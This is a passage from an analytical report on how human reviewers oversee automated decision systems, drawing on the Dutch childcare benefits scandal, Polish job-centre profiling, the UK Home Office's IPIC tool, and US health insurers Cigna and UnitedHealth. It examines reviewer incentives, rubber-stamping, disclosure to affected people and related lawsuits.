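The label "intent or gross negligence" did further harm by implying that a parent had deliberately or very carelessly given wrong information and by barring them from repaying in instalments. Amnesty International reports that the authority gave the label by default to parents it had already marked as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000. Nobody checked what these parents had intended. Of the childcare applications the model selected, 3,085 (12%) led to this label, compared with under 1% for rent benefit.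 The agency's study suggests that the automatic debt threshold may explain the gap, since childcare debts are larger. An explanation of the model's score would not have told a parent any of this. To contest the label, she needed to know that it was based on the size of her debt, not on anything a reviewer had learned about her.

### Objections and appeals

The nearly 93,000 applications the model selected led to 3,700 objections to the agency and 334 appeals. Only about one in sixteen of the agency's benefit cuts led to an objection. In the childcare sample, however, the agency gave way to 46 of the 67 families who objected or asked for a revision. These families may have had stronger cases or better help than the rest, so this success rate may not hold for everyone. Still, it is high for decisions that a person had already checked, and it suggests that many other families gave up a claim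 they could have won.

The study gives the number of appeals but not their outcomes. Amnesty International writes that for many years parents had no chance of proving their innocence. Knowing the model's reasons would probably not have been enough for them to win an appeal. If a court accepted that a missing signature forfeited the whole benefit, it would have ruled the same way whether or not it knew why the agency had checked the file.

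### How the failure came to light

The first warnings came from people who dealt with many parents. According to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after the authority stopped benefits for half its parents, nearly all of them from immigrant backgrounds. The authority may not have used the model to find these parents, because it also searched its records by nationality when it suspected organised fraud. In one such case, it investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality in response to an alert about 120 to 150 people with that nationality.

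The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens questioned the tax agency after receiving a tip in April 2017. In July 2017 the agency replied that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the agency's director withdrew this reply as incorrect or incomplete. That month, investigators visited the agency, questioned staff, and inspected its systems. They also obtained eight scorecards from 2016 to 2019 that listed nationality as an indicator.

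In July 2020, the data protection authority reported three violations: keeping the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, using nationality in the model, and using nationality in searches for organised fraud. It judged the last two discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister. The agency had stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to work on a backlog of objections and complaints. It abandoned the model for good in July 2020.

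A parliamentary committee appointed in July 2020 reported on the whole scandal that December in *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), and the government fell a month later. The report of a second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), appeared in February 2024 and covered the model in more detail. According to the agency's summary, the inquiry found that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigmatised people. It also found that the agency had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

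Compensation has mostly been for the wider scandal rather than for the use of the model. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. Amnesty International objected that a fixed sum did nothing to redress the discrimination. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, the compensation authority has recognised about 5,500 as victims. In December 2024, more than four years after the data protection authority's report, the government had still not decided whether to compensate people for the use of the model.

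### One family or many files

An account of the review could have helped an individual family if it covered the right facts. A dated list of the documents the agency had asked for and received would have been most useful, because parents who had sent the contract could have seen that the agency had lost it. The study found a written report of the review in 561 of the 600 childcare files, so the agency could have provided such an account.

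Dates would also have exposed a breach of procedure. By law, the agency had to send a reminder and wait for the new deadline to pass before it stopped a benefit. In the sample, the agency stopped the benefit in 100 childcare cases from the model. In 88 of these, the family had not fully answered the first letter, but the agency sent a reminder in only 6 of those 88. In some of its procedures, the agency stopped the benefit at the same time as it sent the reminder. Any affected family could have complained about the breach without knowing anything about the model or other families.

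The model's reasons would have helped a single family much less. According to the ministry's analysis, people in the highest risk group stood out on many indicators at once, so most would have stayed in it even if one indicator had been different. A parent who learned that her nationality had raised her score would also have learned that it had not been decisive. She might have had a discrimination claim, but would have found it hard to tell how much her nationality had mattered.

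The pattern was much clearer across many files. Among the 1,000 highest childcare scores, the agency found too many families from cities, without Dutch nationality, with incomes below €20,000 and with only one parent. It did not properly examine the results as a whole until late 2019, six years after it introduced the model. The ministry conceded that until then the agency had evaluated the technology, the reviews and the proceeds, but had not thought enough about which families the model was selecting.

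Reviewers were better placed than parents to notice a pattern because they saw many selected families. If each file had included the main reasons for its score, a reviewer might have noticed within weeks how often nationality was among them. The reviewer would then have needed someone to report this to, and a reason to think that person would listen. The ministry concluded in its 2021 letter that data specialists and reviewers need an effective way to share their findings.

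## Polish job centres and UK immigration enforcement: reviewers discouraged from disagreeing

The Dutch reviewers could decide a case as they saw fit, but they did not know why it had reached them. Reviewers in Polish job centres and British immigration enforcement also had the power to disagree, but they had good reasons not to use it. The Polish advisers knew more about their cases because they interviewed the person, entered the answers and saw the result. They could change that result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. British immigration officials can reject a computer's recommendation, but they have to explain their decision only when they reject it.

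### How Poland sorted the unemployed

In May 2014, Poland's labour ministry introduced a scoring system that divided unemployed people into three profiles. The campaign group Privacy International describes it briefly in *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. A person's profile determined which programmes the local job centre could offer, such as job placement, vocational training, an apprenticeship or an activation allowance. Someone in the wrong profile could therefore miss a course she needed without anybody refusing her application.

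The system scored facts such as age, education, work history, disability and place of residence, along with answers from an interview at the computer. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, each item earned from 0 to 8 points, and the final calculation decided the profile. The system therefore applied a rule written by people rather than a model that learned from past cases.

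The interview supplied 15 of the items, and its questions were less open than they sounded. For example, advisers asked what the main obstacle to returning to work was, but the software accepted only 22 set answers, according to an article by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas for HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. If a woman replies that she looks after her mother in the mornings and that the first bus leaves at nine, her adviser has to decide whether to record a problem with care, transport or availability, and the choice may change her score.

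Advisers thus used their judgement before the software calculated anything. An adviser who disliked the likely result could perhaps have avoided it by choosing a different answer, and override statistics would not have counted this. An adviser could also choose the wrong answer by accident and then see a profile that looked reasonable for the answers on the screen.

Niklas reports that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decisions, describes people whom the system in effect treated as helpless and not worth investing in. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the values built into the tool, calls it "supposedly neutral". The Polish digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon objected that some of the tool's terms rested on stereotypes and led to social exclusion.

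### Why advisers rarely changed a profile

AlgorithmWatch explains that the ministry first intended the profile as advice and left the final say to job centre staff. But the ministry also wanted job centres across the country to decide in a more standardised way. These aims conflicted, because advisers undermined standardisation whenever they used their discretion to change a profile.

After the software calculated a profile, the adviser could accept or refuse it. Early statistics showed that advisers overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, though the rate may have changed before the scheme ended in 2019. A low rate can also mean that most results are acceptable, and with two thirds of people in the middle profile, many cases were probably uncontroversial.

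The advisers' circumstances, however, make it hard to treat their agreement as an endorsement. According to AlgorithmWatch, they mostly lacked time to consider a result in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The EDPS adds that they had too little training and no clear guidelines on when and how to override, and that the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they themselves feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

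Where a manager had banned overrides, the software let the adviser change a profile but she had no authority to do so. Elsewhere she had the authority, at least on paper, and the missing guidelines may have mattered more than they seem to. Suppose she moves a man into a profile that allows an expensive training course, and he is still unemployed a year later. If her supervisor asks why she made the change, she cannot cite a rule that supported it, whereas she could have defended accepting the original profile by pointing to the ministry's software. A written standard for overrides would have helped her recognise a bad result and given her something to cite in her own defence.

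In Poland, this pressure arose because people at each level expected awkward questions about changing the system's result and none about accepting it. Such pressure can arise without anyone wanting bad decisions or setting the kind of volume targets that Robodebt's managers set.

### What jobseekers knew and how the scheme ended

According to Niklas, people who applied for help did not know how the profiling worked. This was partly deliberate. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, another study of the Polish reform, reports that the ministry advised job centre staff to hide the questionnaire and its set answers from the people they interviewed. The ministry presented this as protection against abuse, since people who knew the options might have given whichever answer led to the best help.

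Concealment excluded the person most likely to notice a mistake, though the worry behind it was not absurd. The woman with the nine o'clock bus could not object that her adviser had recorded a transport problem when the real obstacle was her mother's care. The adviser was also the only reviewer, and an adviser who has misunderstood an answer will usually misunderstand it again when she checks the result. The woman needed to see her recorded answers, and an account of the review that gave only her final profile would not have helped.

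Jobseekers had no right to appeal against their profiles. Panoptykon called for one, and for rules based in generally binding law, not only in internal regulations. Its report drew on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Without such evidence, a jobseeker could have learned that her own adviser had accepted her profile, but not that advisers accepted nearly all profiles or that some were afraid to do otherwise.

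The scheme later came before Poland's Constitutional Tribunal and ended in 2019. GISWatch calls the outcome a successful human rights intervention. It is difficult to judge how much the evidence about advisers contributed, because critics had also attacked the scheme for discrimination, secrecy and its weak legal basis. Any one of those objections could have justified ending it, even if every adviser had checked every profile carefully.

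Ending the scheme protected people who registered as unemployed afterwards, but it did not by itself help someone who had missed a training course in 2015 because of a wrong profile and perhaps never learned that she had been profiled.

### The Home Office's tool for prioritising immigration cases

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). According to Eastern Eye (2024), citing *The Guardian*, the tool was introduced in 2019 or 2020, and its cases include those of about 41,000 asylum seekers facing removal action. The tool recommends enforcement action against children as well as adults.

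The department explained the tool to the ICO, the data protection regulator, which also handles freedom of information complaints. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) quotes the explanation at length. Officials write "business rules" that select records meeting certain conditions and recommend an immigration action to consider next. Managers can narrow the selection to suit their priorities, and the tool returns the cases in priority order. A staff member then accepts each recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not.

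The actual conditions are secret, but a rule of this type might select everyone whose final appeal has failed and who has no other application open, and recommend that an official consider their return. The Home Office says that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, was not trained on data and does no profiling, but Privacy International calls it AI. As the department describes it, IPIC resembles the Polish points system more than the Dutch model, though the official's task is much the same in all three.

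Privacy International and the Home Office also disagree about what the recommendations concern. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that training materials refer to deportations, immigration bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens could stay in Britain after Brexit. The Home Office denies using IPIC for decisions on applications to enter or remain, removal directions or bail. It says IPIC only recommends which case an official should take up. The ICO accepted this and did not agree that the training guide indicated a wider use.

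Both accounts could be accurate. A tool can recommend that an official review somebody's bail conditions without recommending any particular condition, and the department argued that it had to answer information requests literally. The distinction matters less to the person concerned, who will not face removal that week if nobody opens their file. As the Dutch families found, selection can matter a great deal when strict rules apply to whoever is selected.

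Mistakes in the records make the official's check more important. The tool draws on data about detention, health, vulnerability and the GPS tags that some people on immigration bail must wear. According to Privacy International, thousands of people have appeared in immigration records with a wrong name, photograph or immigration status. The tool will apply its rules to the record as it stands, but an official who opens the file may notice that the photograph shows somebody else.

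### An explanation for rejecting, none for accepting

Privacy International found from the disclosed documents that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that both features push officials towards accepting, particularly when they have targets to meet and a backlog of cases.

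In a general defence of its reviews, the Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject those they consider inappropriate. It says that a person reviews every recommendation that leads to a decision affecting an irregular migrant, and that the caseworker always makes the final decision. It also says that accepting a recommendation does not start the recommended action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system.

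If staff do receive that encouragement, they are better off than the Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides. But the department does not dispute the unequal duty to explain in any of these statements. Even without a target for acceptances, a department can press officials to finish a certain number of cases, which has a similar effect if accepting is quicker. The extra step in the casework system might give an official a chance to think again, or it might only be data entry. The department did not tell the ICO how often officials reject a recommendation, at least in the statements the notice quotes, so outsiders cannot compare the rate with Poland's.

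It does check the tool once a year by taking a random sample of data from a feature or business rule. This could reveal a badly written rule, but not necessarily an official who accepts recommendations without reading the files, because the rule may be sound even when the record is wrong.

The problem is asking officials for an explanation only when they reject a recommendation. Asking for one then is sensible, because explanations of rejections help the people who write the rules see where a rule goes wrong, whereas an acceptance seems to give them nothing to correct. An official who departs from the department's own priorities can also reasonably expect to have to say why.

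### What the difference does to a reviewer's incentives

In an invented example, an official has ten recommendations, and one of them is wrong. Reading a file takes him five minutes, so he needs 50 minutes to read all ten and find the wrong one. He is conscientious but busy, and would spend up to an hour to prevent a mistake of this kind, so he reads the files.

Now suppose he has to write an explanation for each rejection, which takes 15 minutes. Finding and rejecting the wrong recommendation then takes him 65 minutes, more than he is willing to spend, so he is better off accepting all ten without opening them. The duty to explain removes his reason to look for mistakes, even though it applies only after he finds one.

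If he also had to spend 15 minutes explaining each acceptance, he would write ten explanations whatever he did. Reading the files would again add only 50 minutes to his work, so he would read them. The department could achieve the same by requiring no explanations. His incentive to read the files depends on how much longer it takes to explain a disagreement than an acceptance.

The example leaves a lot out. Some officials read every file because it is their job, and others would accept every recommendation even if rejecting one took little effort. Choosing a short explanation from a list might take seconds and make hardly any difference. But the direction of the effect seems clear, and it should be strongest where recommendations are usually right, because an official then has to read many files to find one mistake.

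The effect of the time limits is harder to assess. Privacy International argues that the longer period for changing a rejection also pushes officials towards acceptance. But a cautious official might instead reject when in doubt, because he can reverse a rejection later. The arrangement is worse for the person affected, because a mistaken acceptance becomes final sooner than a mistaken rejection.

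### No record of why the reviewer agreed

Dropping the duty to explain would remove officials' disincentive to reject recommendations, but it would leave no reasons on file for anybody. Reasons now exist only when an official rejects a recommendation. The people in those cases need reasons least, because the official has spared them the action. Someone may face removal after an official accepts a recommendation, and the official need not record why removal seemed appropriate.

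She is then in the same position as Ruth, because the system records the same acceptance whether the official studied the file or clicked immediately. If a court or regulator asks him about the decision a year later, he will have to rely on memory, and he has a strong incentive to remember reviewing the file carefully.

The department loses information too. Its explanations cover only recommendations that officials recognised as wrong. A wrong recommendation that everybody accepts produces no explanation and may well look like a success for the rule, so the people who write the rules would learn very little about the mistakes that officials miss.

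If officials had to explain acceptances, the official in the example would spend 200 minutes instead of 65 on ten cases, and he would soon find a sentence he could paste into all of them. A much shorter entry could serve most of the same purpose if it had to include something he could learn only from the file, such as the date of the latest medical report and whether it affected his decision. The department could require this for the most harmful actions and rely on samples for the rest.

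The EDPS wants deployers to presume that a process is automated where reviewers rely heavily on the system's recommendations, and to organise oversight as if the system were acting alone. On that approach, the Home Office would have to show that its process is not automated, and pointing out that a person clicks "accept" would not be enough. It would need evidence of what officials do before they accept or reject a recommendation, which it currently collects mainly when they reject one.

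### How the British documents became public

On 18 October 2023, someone sent the Home Office seven questions about IPIC under the Freedom of Information Act. The ICO's notice does not name the requester, but the dates and the dispute match Privacy International's account of its own requests. Two of the questions were about the human check. The requester asked what information a caseworker receives with a recommendation, and also asked for the training materials.

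The Home Office answered within weeks but refused both of those requests, and in March 2024 it upheld the refusal after an internal review. He complained to the ICO in May, and the ICO had to issue a formal information notice to get a response from the department. On 1 October 2024, almost a year after the request, the department released redacted user guides and more of its data protection impact assessment, which sets out the tool's risks to people's privacy.

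The Home Office argued that people could use the remaining details to make their cases look unimportant and avoid enforcement. The complainant replied that knowing what a tool recommends does not reveal how to influence it, because a person would also need to know how much each factor counts and be able to control those factors. In November the ICO sided with the Home Office on the remaining redactions. By then the unequal duty to explain was already public, and it is difficult to see how a migrant could use that fact to evade immigration control.

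The guides were published, but Privacy International found that the Home Office gave migrants no information about the tool or how it used their data. According to the ICO's notice, anyone can ask for a copy of the data held about them. But people have to suspect that the data exists before they ask for it, and if an official accepted a recommendation without giving reasons, even a complete copy of the file would not contain any.

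On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO again, this time under data protection law. According to its article *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the complaint draws on the group's own research, documents obtained by other organisations and evidence from lawyers who represent migrants. It covers IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses when reviewing electronic monitoring. The group alleges that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review, and that they cannot challenge the tools because they are told too little about them. *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* comes with redacted manuals for caseworkers and managers, so others can check the group's reading of them.

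According to Computer Weekly, the 94-page submission follows a successful complaint by the same group about the GPS tagging of asylum seekers. As of October 2026, the ICO does not appear to have published a decision on the new complaint, so the claim that officials rubber-stamp recommendations remains an allegation. The guides support the claim by showing that accepting a recommendation is easier than rejecting it, but they cannot show how officials behave.

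### Who found the facts and who benefited

In both countries, outside organisations discovered how the human check worked, and their findings applied to everyone subject to it. Panoptykon had job centre figures and staff accounts, so it could show that advisers rarely disagreed with the software and why. Privacy International had manuals that showed what the software required of officials, but it had no figures on how often they rejected its recommendations. Such figures, along with staff accounts, would let the ICO test whether British officials feel free to reject them. In Poland, manuals would have shown whether the software itself made overriding harder or whether the pressure came mostly from managers.

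Neither investigation gave individuals the information they would need to reopen their cases. A Polish jobseeker would have benefited from a copy of her recorded answers and a note of whether the job centre's manager allowed overrides. Somebody facing removal from Britain would need to know that IPIC had recommended the action and which parts of their file the official had read before accepting the recommendation. The job centre and the Home Office could have recorded these facts cheaply at the time. Years later, an investigator can recover the manual and perhaps the statistics, but not an official's reasons if nobody recorded them.

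## US health insurance: how much time and freedom reviewers had

Journalists investigating the US health insurer Cigna obtained figures on how many refusals individual doctors had signed. Privacy International lacked comparable figures in Britain. US insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and in many states a company doctor must review the claim first. Patients are suing Cigna and a larger insurer, UnitedHealth, because they believe software made decisions the companies had promised to leave to clinicians. Neither case has reached trial, so much of the evidence about the reviewers still consists of news reports or allegations.

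### How Cigna matched claims to rules

Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to review claims for about 50 cheap tests and treatments. After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. Software checks whether Cigna considers the procedure necessary for that diagnosis. For a vitamin D test, for example, Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically, which it says happens with 94% of PxDx claims.

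Cigna calls PxDx simple sorting technology, not artificial intelligence. In its answer to the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Like the Polish profiling system, PxDx applies rules that people wrote. Whatever PxDx is called, a patient whose codes do not match needs to know what the doctor did next.

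Cigna says that its medical directors, the doctors it employs to assess claims, review the mismatches. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published a very different account based on internal documents and interviews. Former employees said that medical directors saw no patient records and signed refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed PxDx, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these refusals.

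### What 1.2 seconds can show

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. It attributed the average to company documents but did not explain how it was calculated. The figure might be the time a batch was open divided by the number of claims in it. The former doctor's description works out at 0.2 seconds per claim, so he was evidently describing a different measurement.

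The number of refusals is strong evidence even without the average time per claim. An internal spreadsheet listed 121,000 refusals under one medical director for January and February 2022. If she had worked only on these claims, eight hours a day for 40 days, she would have had nine and a half seconds for each, hardly enough to open a patient's file and read it. At the average of 1.2 seconds each, she would have needed about 40 hours, or one working week. Both calculations depend on what the spreadsheet counted. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that it showed total denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

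A doctor can decide some claims quickly without being careless. If Cigna never covers chemical peels for wrinkles, for example, a doctor may need only a few seconds to refuse one. But a doctor who sees only the codes can add little to the software's comparison. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims the system sent for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

Cigna also had a financial reason not to have doctors open the files. Former executives told ProPublica that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process in the usual way, with a nurse screening the claim before a medical director reviewed it, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. On the executives' estimate,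 a full review of each claim would have cost more than that, so the plan seems to have made financial sense only if doctors spent very little time on each one. The refusals may still have been correct, since Cigna had until then paid for every such test without checking whether the patient needed it.

Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. Cigna says the directors have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to its clients, such as employers. But measuring their speed gave them a reason to choose the quickest option, which in PxDx was to refuse the claim, because the software had already prepared the refusal.

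### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". It said it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to elaborate. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments to doctors and complained of media misrepresentations. It also pointed out that the review takes place after patients have had the treatment, and that their doctors can resubmit a bill with a corrected code.

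RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* gives Cigna some outside support. It objects that ProPublica's article left out clinical details needed to judge its main example, and points out that many insurers, including Medicare (the public scheme mainly for older people), have rules on which diagnoses justify a test. These are fair points about whether Cigna should have paid, but they do not establish that a doctor considered the claim.

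The company's defence in court has the same limitation. When Cigna (2024) asked a judge to dismiss the patients' lawsuit, it relied on Muney's explanation, in the ProPublica article, that PxDx cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. That explanation justifies the rules, but Muney had also told the journalists that there was no review.

### What patients learned from their letters

The article's main example is Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland whose doctor ordered a vitamin D test because he had bone pain. The test confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying in a letter with a medical director's signature that the test was not "medically necessary". A patient would assume from this that a doctor had considered his case. Van Terheyden found the wording vague and suspected that the medical director had not taken much care, but he knew nothing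 about PxDx. According to the records ProPublica saw, his claim was one of roughly 60,000 that she refused in one month.

Van Terheyden appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. He then went to an independent reviewer, who found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The second Cigna doctor had apparently consulted the records, so the claim might have been refused the first time even if the first doctor had opened the file.

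A Cigna medical officer later stated in court that after every PxDx refusal the company sends the patient and the doctor a separate letter listing the services and diagnosis codes on the bill and the coverage policy it applied. The letter can help a doctor who entered the wrong code, but a patient could not learn from these details whether the medical director had opened the file. The batches, the scorecards and the number of refusals became public only because former staff talked to journalists, who also obtained internal documents.

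### Whether pushing a button counts as deciding

The patients' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's insurance policies promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna argued that its doctors had made the decisions, using PxDx. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the policy wording does not let an algorithm decide just because a medical director "pushes the button". In the terms of Baum and Laux's paper, the doctor was a gate, because no refusal went out without her, but the court held that this did not satisfy the policy wording.

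The court also considered a California law that lets only licensed clinicians refuse care as medically unnecessary. It reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage, however, the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, and it has not found that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

The court dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. It let some of them continue with the complaint about how Cigna made its decisions, and they could seek an order to change the practice. Patients may therefore be able to challenge a missing review without first proving that Cigna owed them money. This fits the argument that people are owed due consideration even when a refusal is correct.

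Three patients lost this part of the case because they could not show that Cigna had used PxDx on their claims. The medical officer stated that Cigna had sent none of them a PxDx letter, and the court took this as evidence that Cigna had not used the procedure. The patients alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose PxDx, but they had no evidence. Cigna held the records, so they faced the same circular problem as Ruth.

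According to the complaint, Cigna sent Randall Rentsch a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx without explaining it, and he learned what the procedure was only from the article in 2023. By then, the three-year limit in his plan had passed. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California refused to extend that limit for his claim to the benefits because, by his own account, the letter had named PxDx. It allowed his claim about how Cigna made the decision to proceed, because the time limit for that claim depended on what he actually knew. Cigna has since denied sending him a letter on that date about the treatment in question.

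The parties are still gathering evidence. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Lawyers have questioned several of its witnesses, partly in coordination with a second class action in Connecticut. The parties asked the court to give the patients until 29 October 2026 to apply to represent a wider class of policyholders. The existing schedule sets the trial for November 2027.

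### UnitedHealth and the length of a stay

In the UnitedHealth case, the main concern is how free staff were to disagree with estimates from the company's tool, nH Predict. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing facility after a broken hip. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that it compares details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of millions of earlier patients. A UnitedHealth subsidiary called naviHealth, which has since changed its name, developed the tool, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, an article by the trade outlet Becker's. The lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that people can choose in place of standard Medicare.

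STAT also reported that managers set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the tool's estimate. For a 20-day estimate, that is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, a care coordinator could hardly ever depart from the estimate. If they applied it to her average, she could let one patient stay three days longer, but she would have to offset nearly all of that time with shorter stays for other patients. Either way, the target would limit her freedom to disagree with the tool, even if no rule forbade it. An insurer can reasonably want to avoid unnecessary weeks in a nursing facility, but managers who tie a target to the estimate are assuming that it is correct for nearly everyone.

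The families suing UnitedHealth allege that it used nH Predict in place of doctors. The company denies that the tool decides coverage and calls that idea a "faulty premise" of the lawsuit. A judge dismissed several of the families' claims because federal law overrides them. He let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, since its plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. No court has yet ruled on whether the staff and physicians made them.

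### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota decided which documents the families may see (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions. The company does not have to produce the source code, the data or the medical guidelines on which the tool is based, because the judge was not persuaded that these were relevant to the contract claims. Whether a physician made a decision depends much more on what the physician did than on the code.

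The company had supplied documents on how it evaluated its medical directors, but not its care coordinators, who deal with patients and facilities. The judge ordered it to also supply documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of all coordinators who make recommendations on post-hospital care. These documents matter because a doctor may sign the refusal while a coordinator's recommendation largely determines the decision. The families could also use them to compare how managers treated staff before and after the tool was introduced in July 2019. If the reported 1% target existed, the documents could show how managers enforced it.

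UnitedHealth also has an internal AI Review Board, but argued that the board's work was irrelevant to the contract. The judge disagreed and ordered the company to name the board's members and produce its documents on nH Predict. A company that cites a review board as a safeguard would have trouble arguing that others don't need to know what the board did.

The order also covers documents about government investigations. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, a Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This rise is a good reason to examine the tool, but stricter instructions to staff could also have caused it. Records of what managers asked of staff might help show whether the tool or the instructions contributed to it.

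The court had earlier refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of disclosure to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. With only those few files, the families might have found a doctor's name on every decision and had no way to discover whether thousands of other decisions had followed nH Predict's estimates.

In May, the court moved the remaining deadlines for evidence and class certification in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth has since asked to add a new defence about damages. The families opposed this on 17 August in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), saying the request is more than a year late.

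### What successful appeals show

The families also allege that UnitedHealth loses about 90% of the appeals against its denials. This does not mean that 90% of all its denials were wrong.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal against 10, and the appeal body reverses 9. Assume that it always decides correctly. Nine denials were then certainly wrong and one was right, but nobody has examined the other 990. The same result could come about in very different ways:

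| Wrong denials among the 1,000 | Appeals against wrong denials | Appeals against correct denials |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 9 of 100, or 9% | 1 of 900, or 0.1% |
| 500 (50%) | 9 of 500, or 1.8% | 1 of 500, or 0.2% |
| 900 (90%) | 9 of 900, or 1% | 1 of 100, or 1% |

The insurer loses 90% of appeals in every row. In the first row, patients who were wrongly denied are 81 times as likely to appeal as those who were correctly denied. They are nine times as likely in the second row and equally likely in the third. The reversal rate equals the error rate only if both groups appeal equally often.

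There are good reasons to expect a difference. A patient is more likely to appeal if her doctor tells her that the insurer has made a mistake and offers to write a letter. That would make the error rate lower than 90%. But the rate could be higher than 90% if wrong denials fall mostly on patients who are too ill to appeal.

Appeal bodies also make mistakes, as van Terheyden's first appeal suggests. A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The patient may have sent a document that was missing from the file, or the insurer may have conceded because fighting over a small bill costs too much. Some mistakes never appear in the appeal figures because the doctor corrects a code and sends the bill again.

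An independent clinician could estimate the error rate among unappealed denials by examining a random sample of them. If she looked at 200 and found 20 wrong, the rate would be about 10%, give or take four percentage points. She should not know how the insurer decided each case, since that could influence her. To assess the reviewers, she would also need to record whether the evidence against the denial was already in the file when the insurer issued it. If it was, a proper review should have caught the mistake; if it wasn't, the patient may have a good claim for the money but not much of a complaint about the review.

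According to the complaint against Cigna, roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure taken from research on a different group of health plans. In an internal document that ProPublica saw, Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal. For 300,000 refusals, that would be 600 appeals at the first rate and 15,000 at the second. Either way, at least 95% of refusals would stand without anyone checking them again. The first review is therefore more important, and an insurer cannot learn much about it by counting the appeals it loses.

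### Rules that require a clinician

The California court relied on section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has applied the same principle to AI since January 2025. Insurers may use AI when reviewing requests, but the AI may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. It must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data.

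Muney said that requiring a clinician would be an "administrative hassle" and would force insurers to hire many more medical directors. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California acknowledged that, under the rule, Californians can no longer choose a cheaper plan without clinician review. It treated this as a reason to count the rule as insurance regulation, which states may impose even on many plans that federal law otherwise governs.

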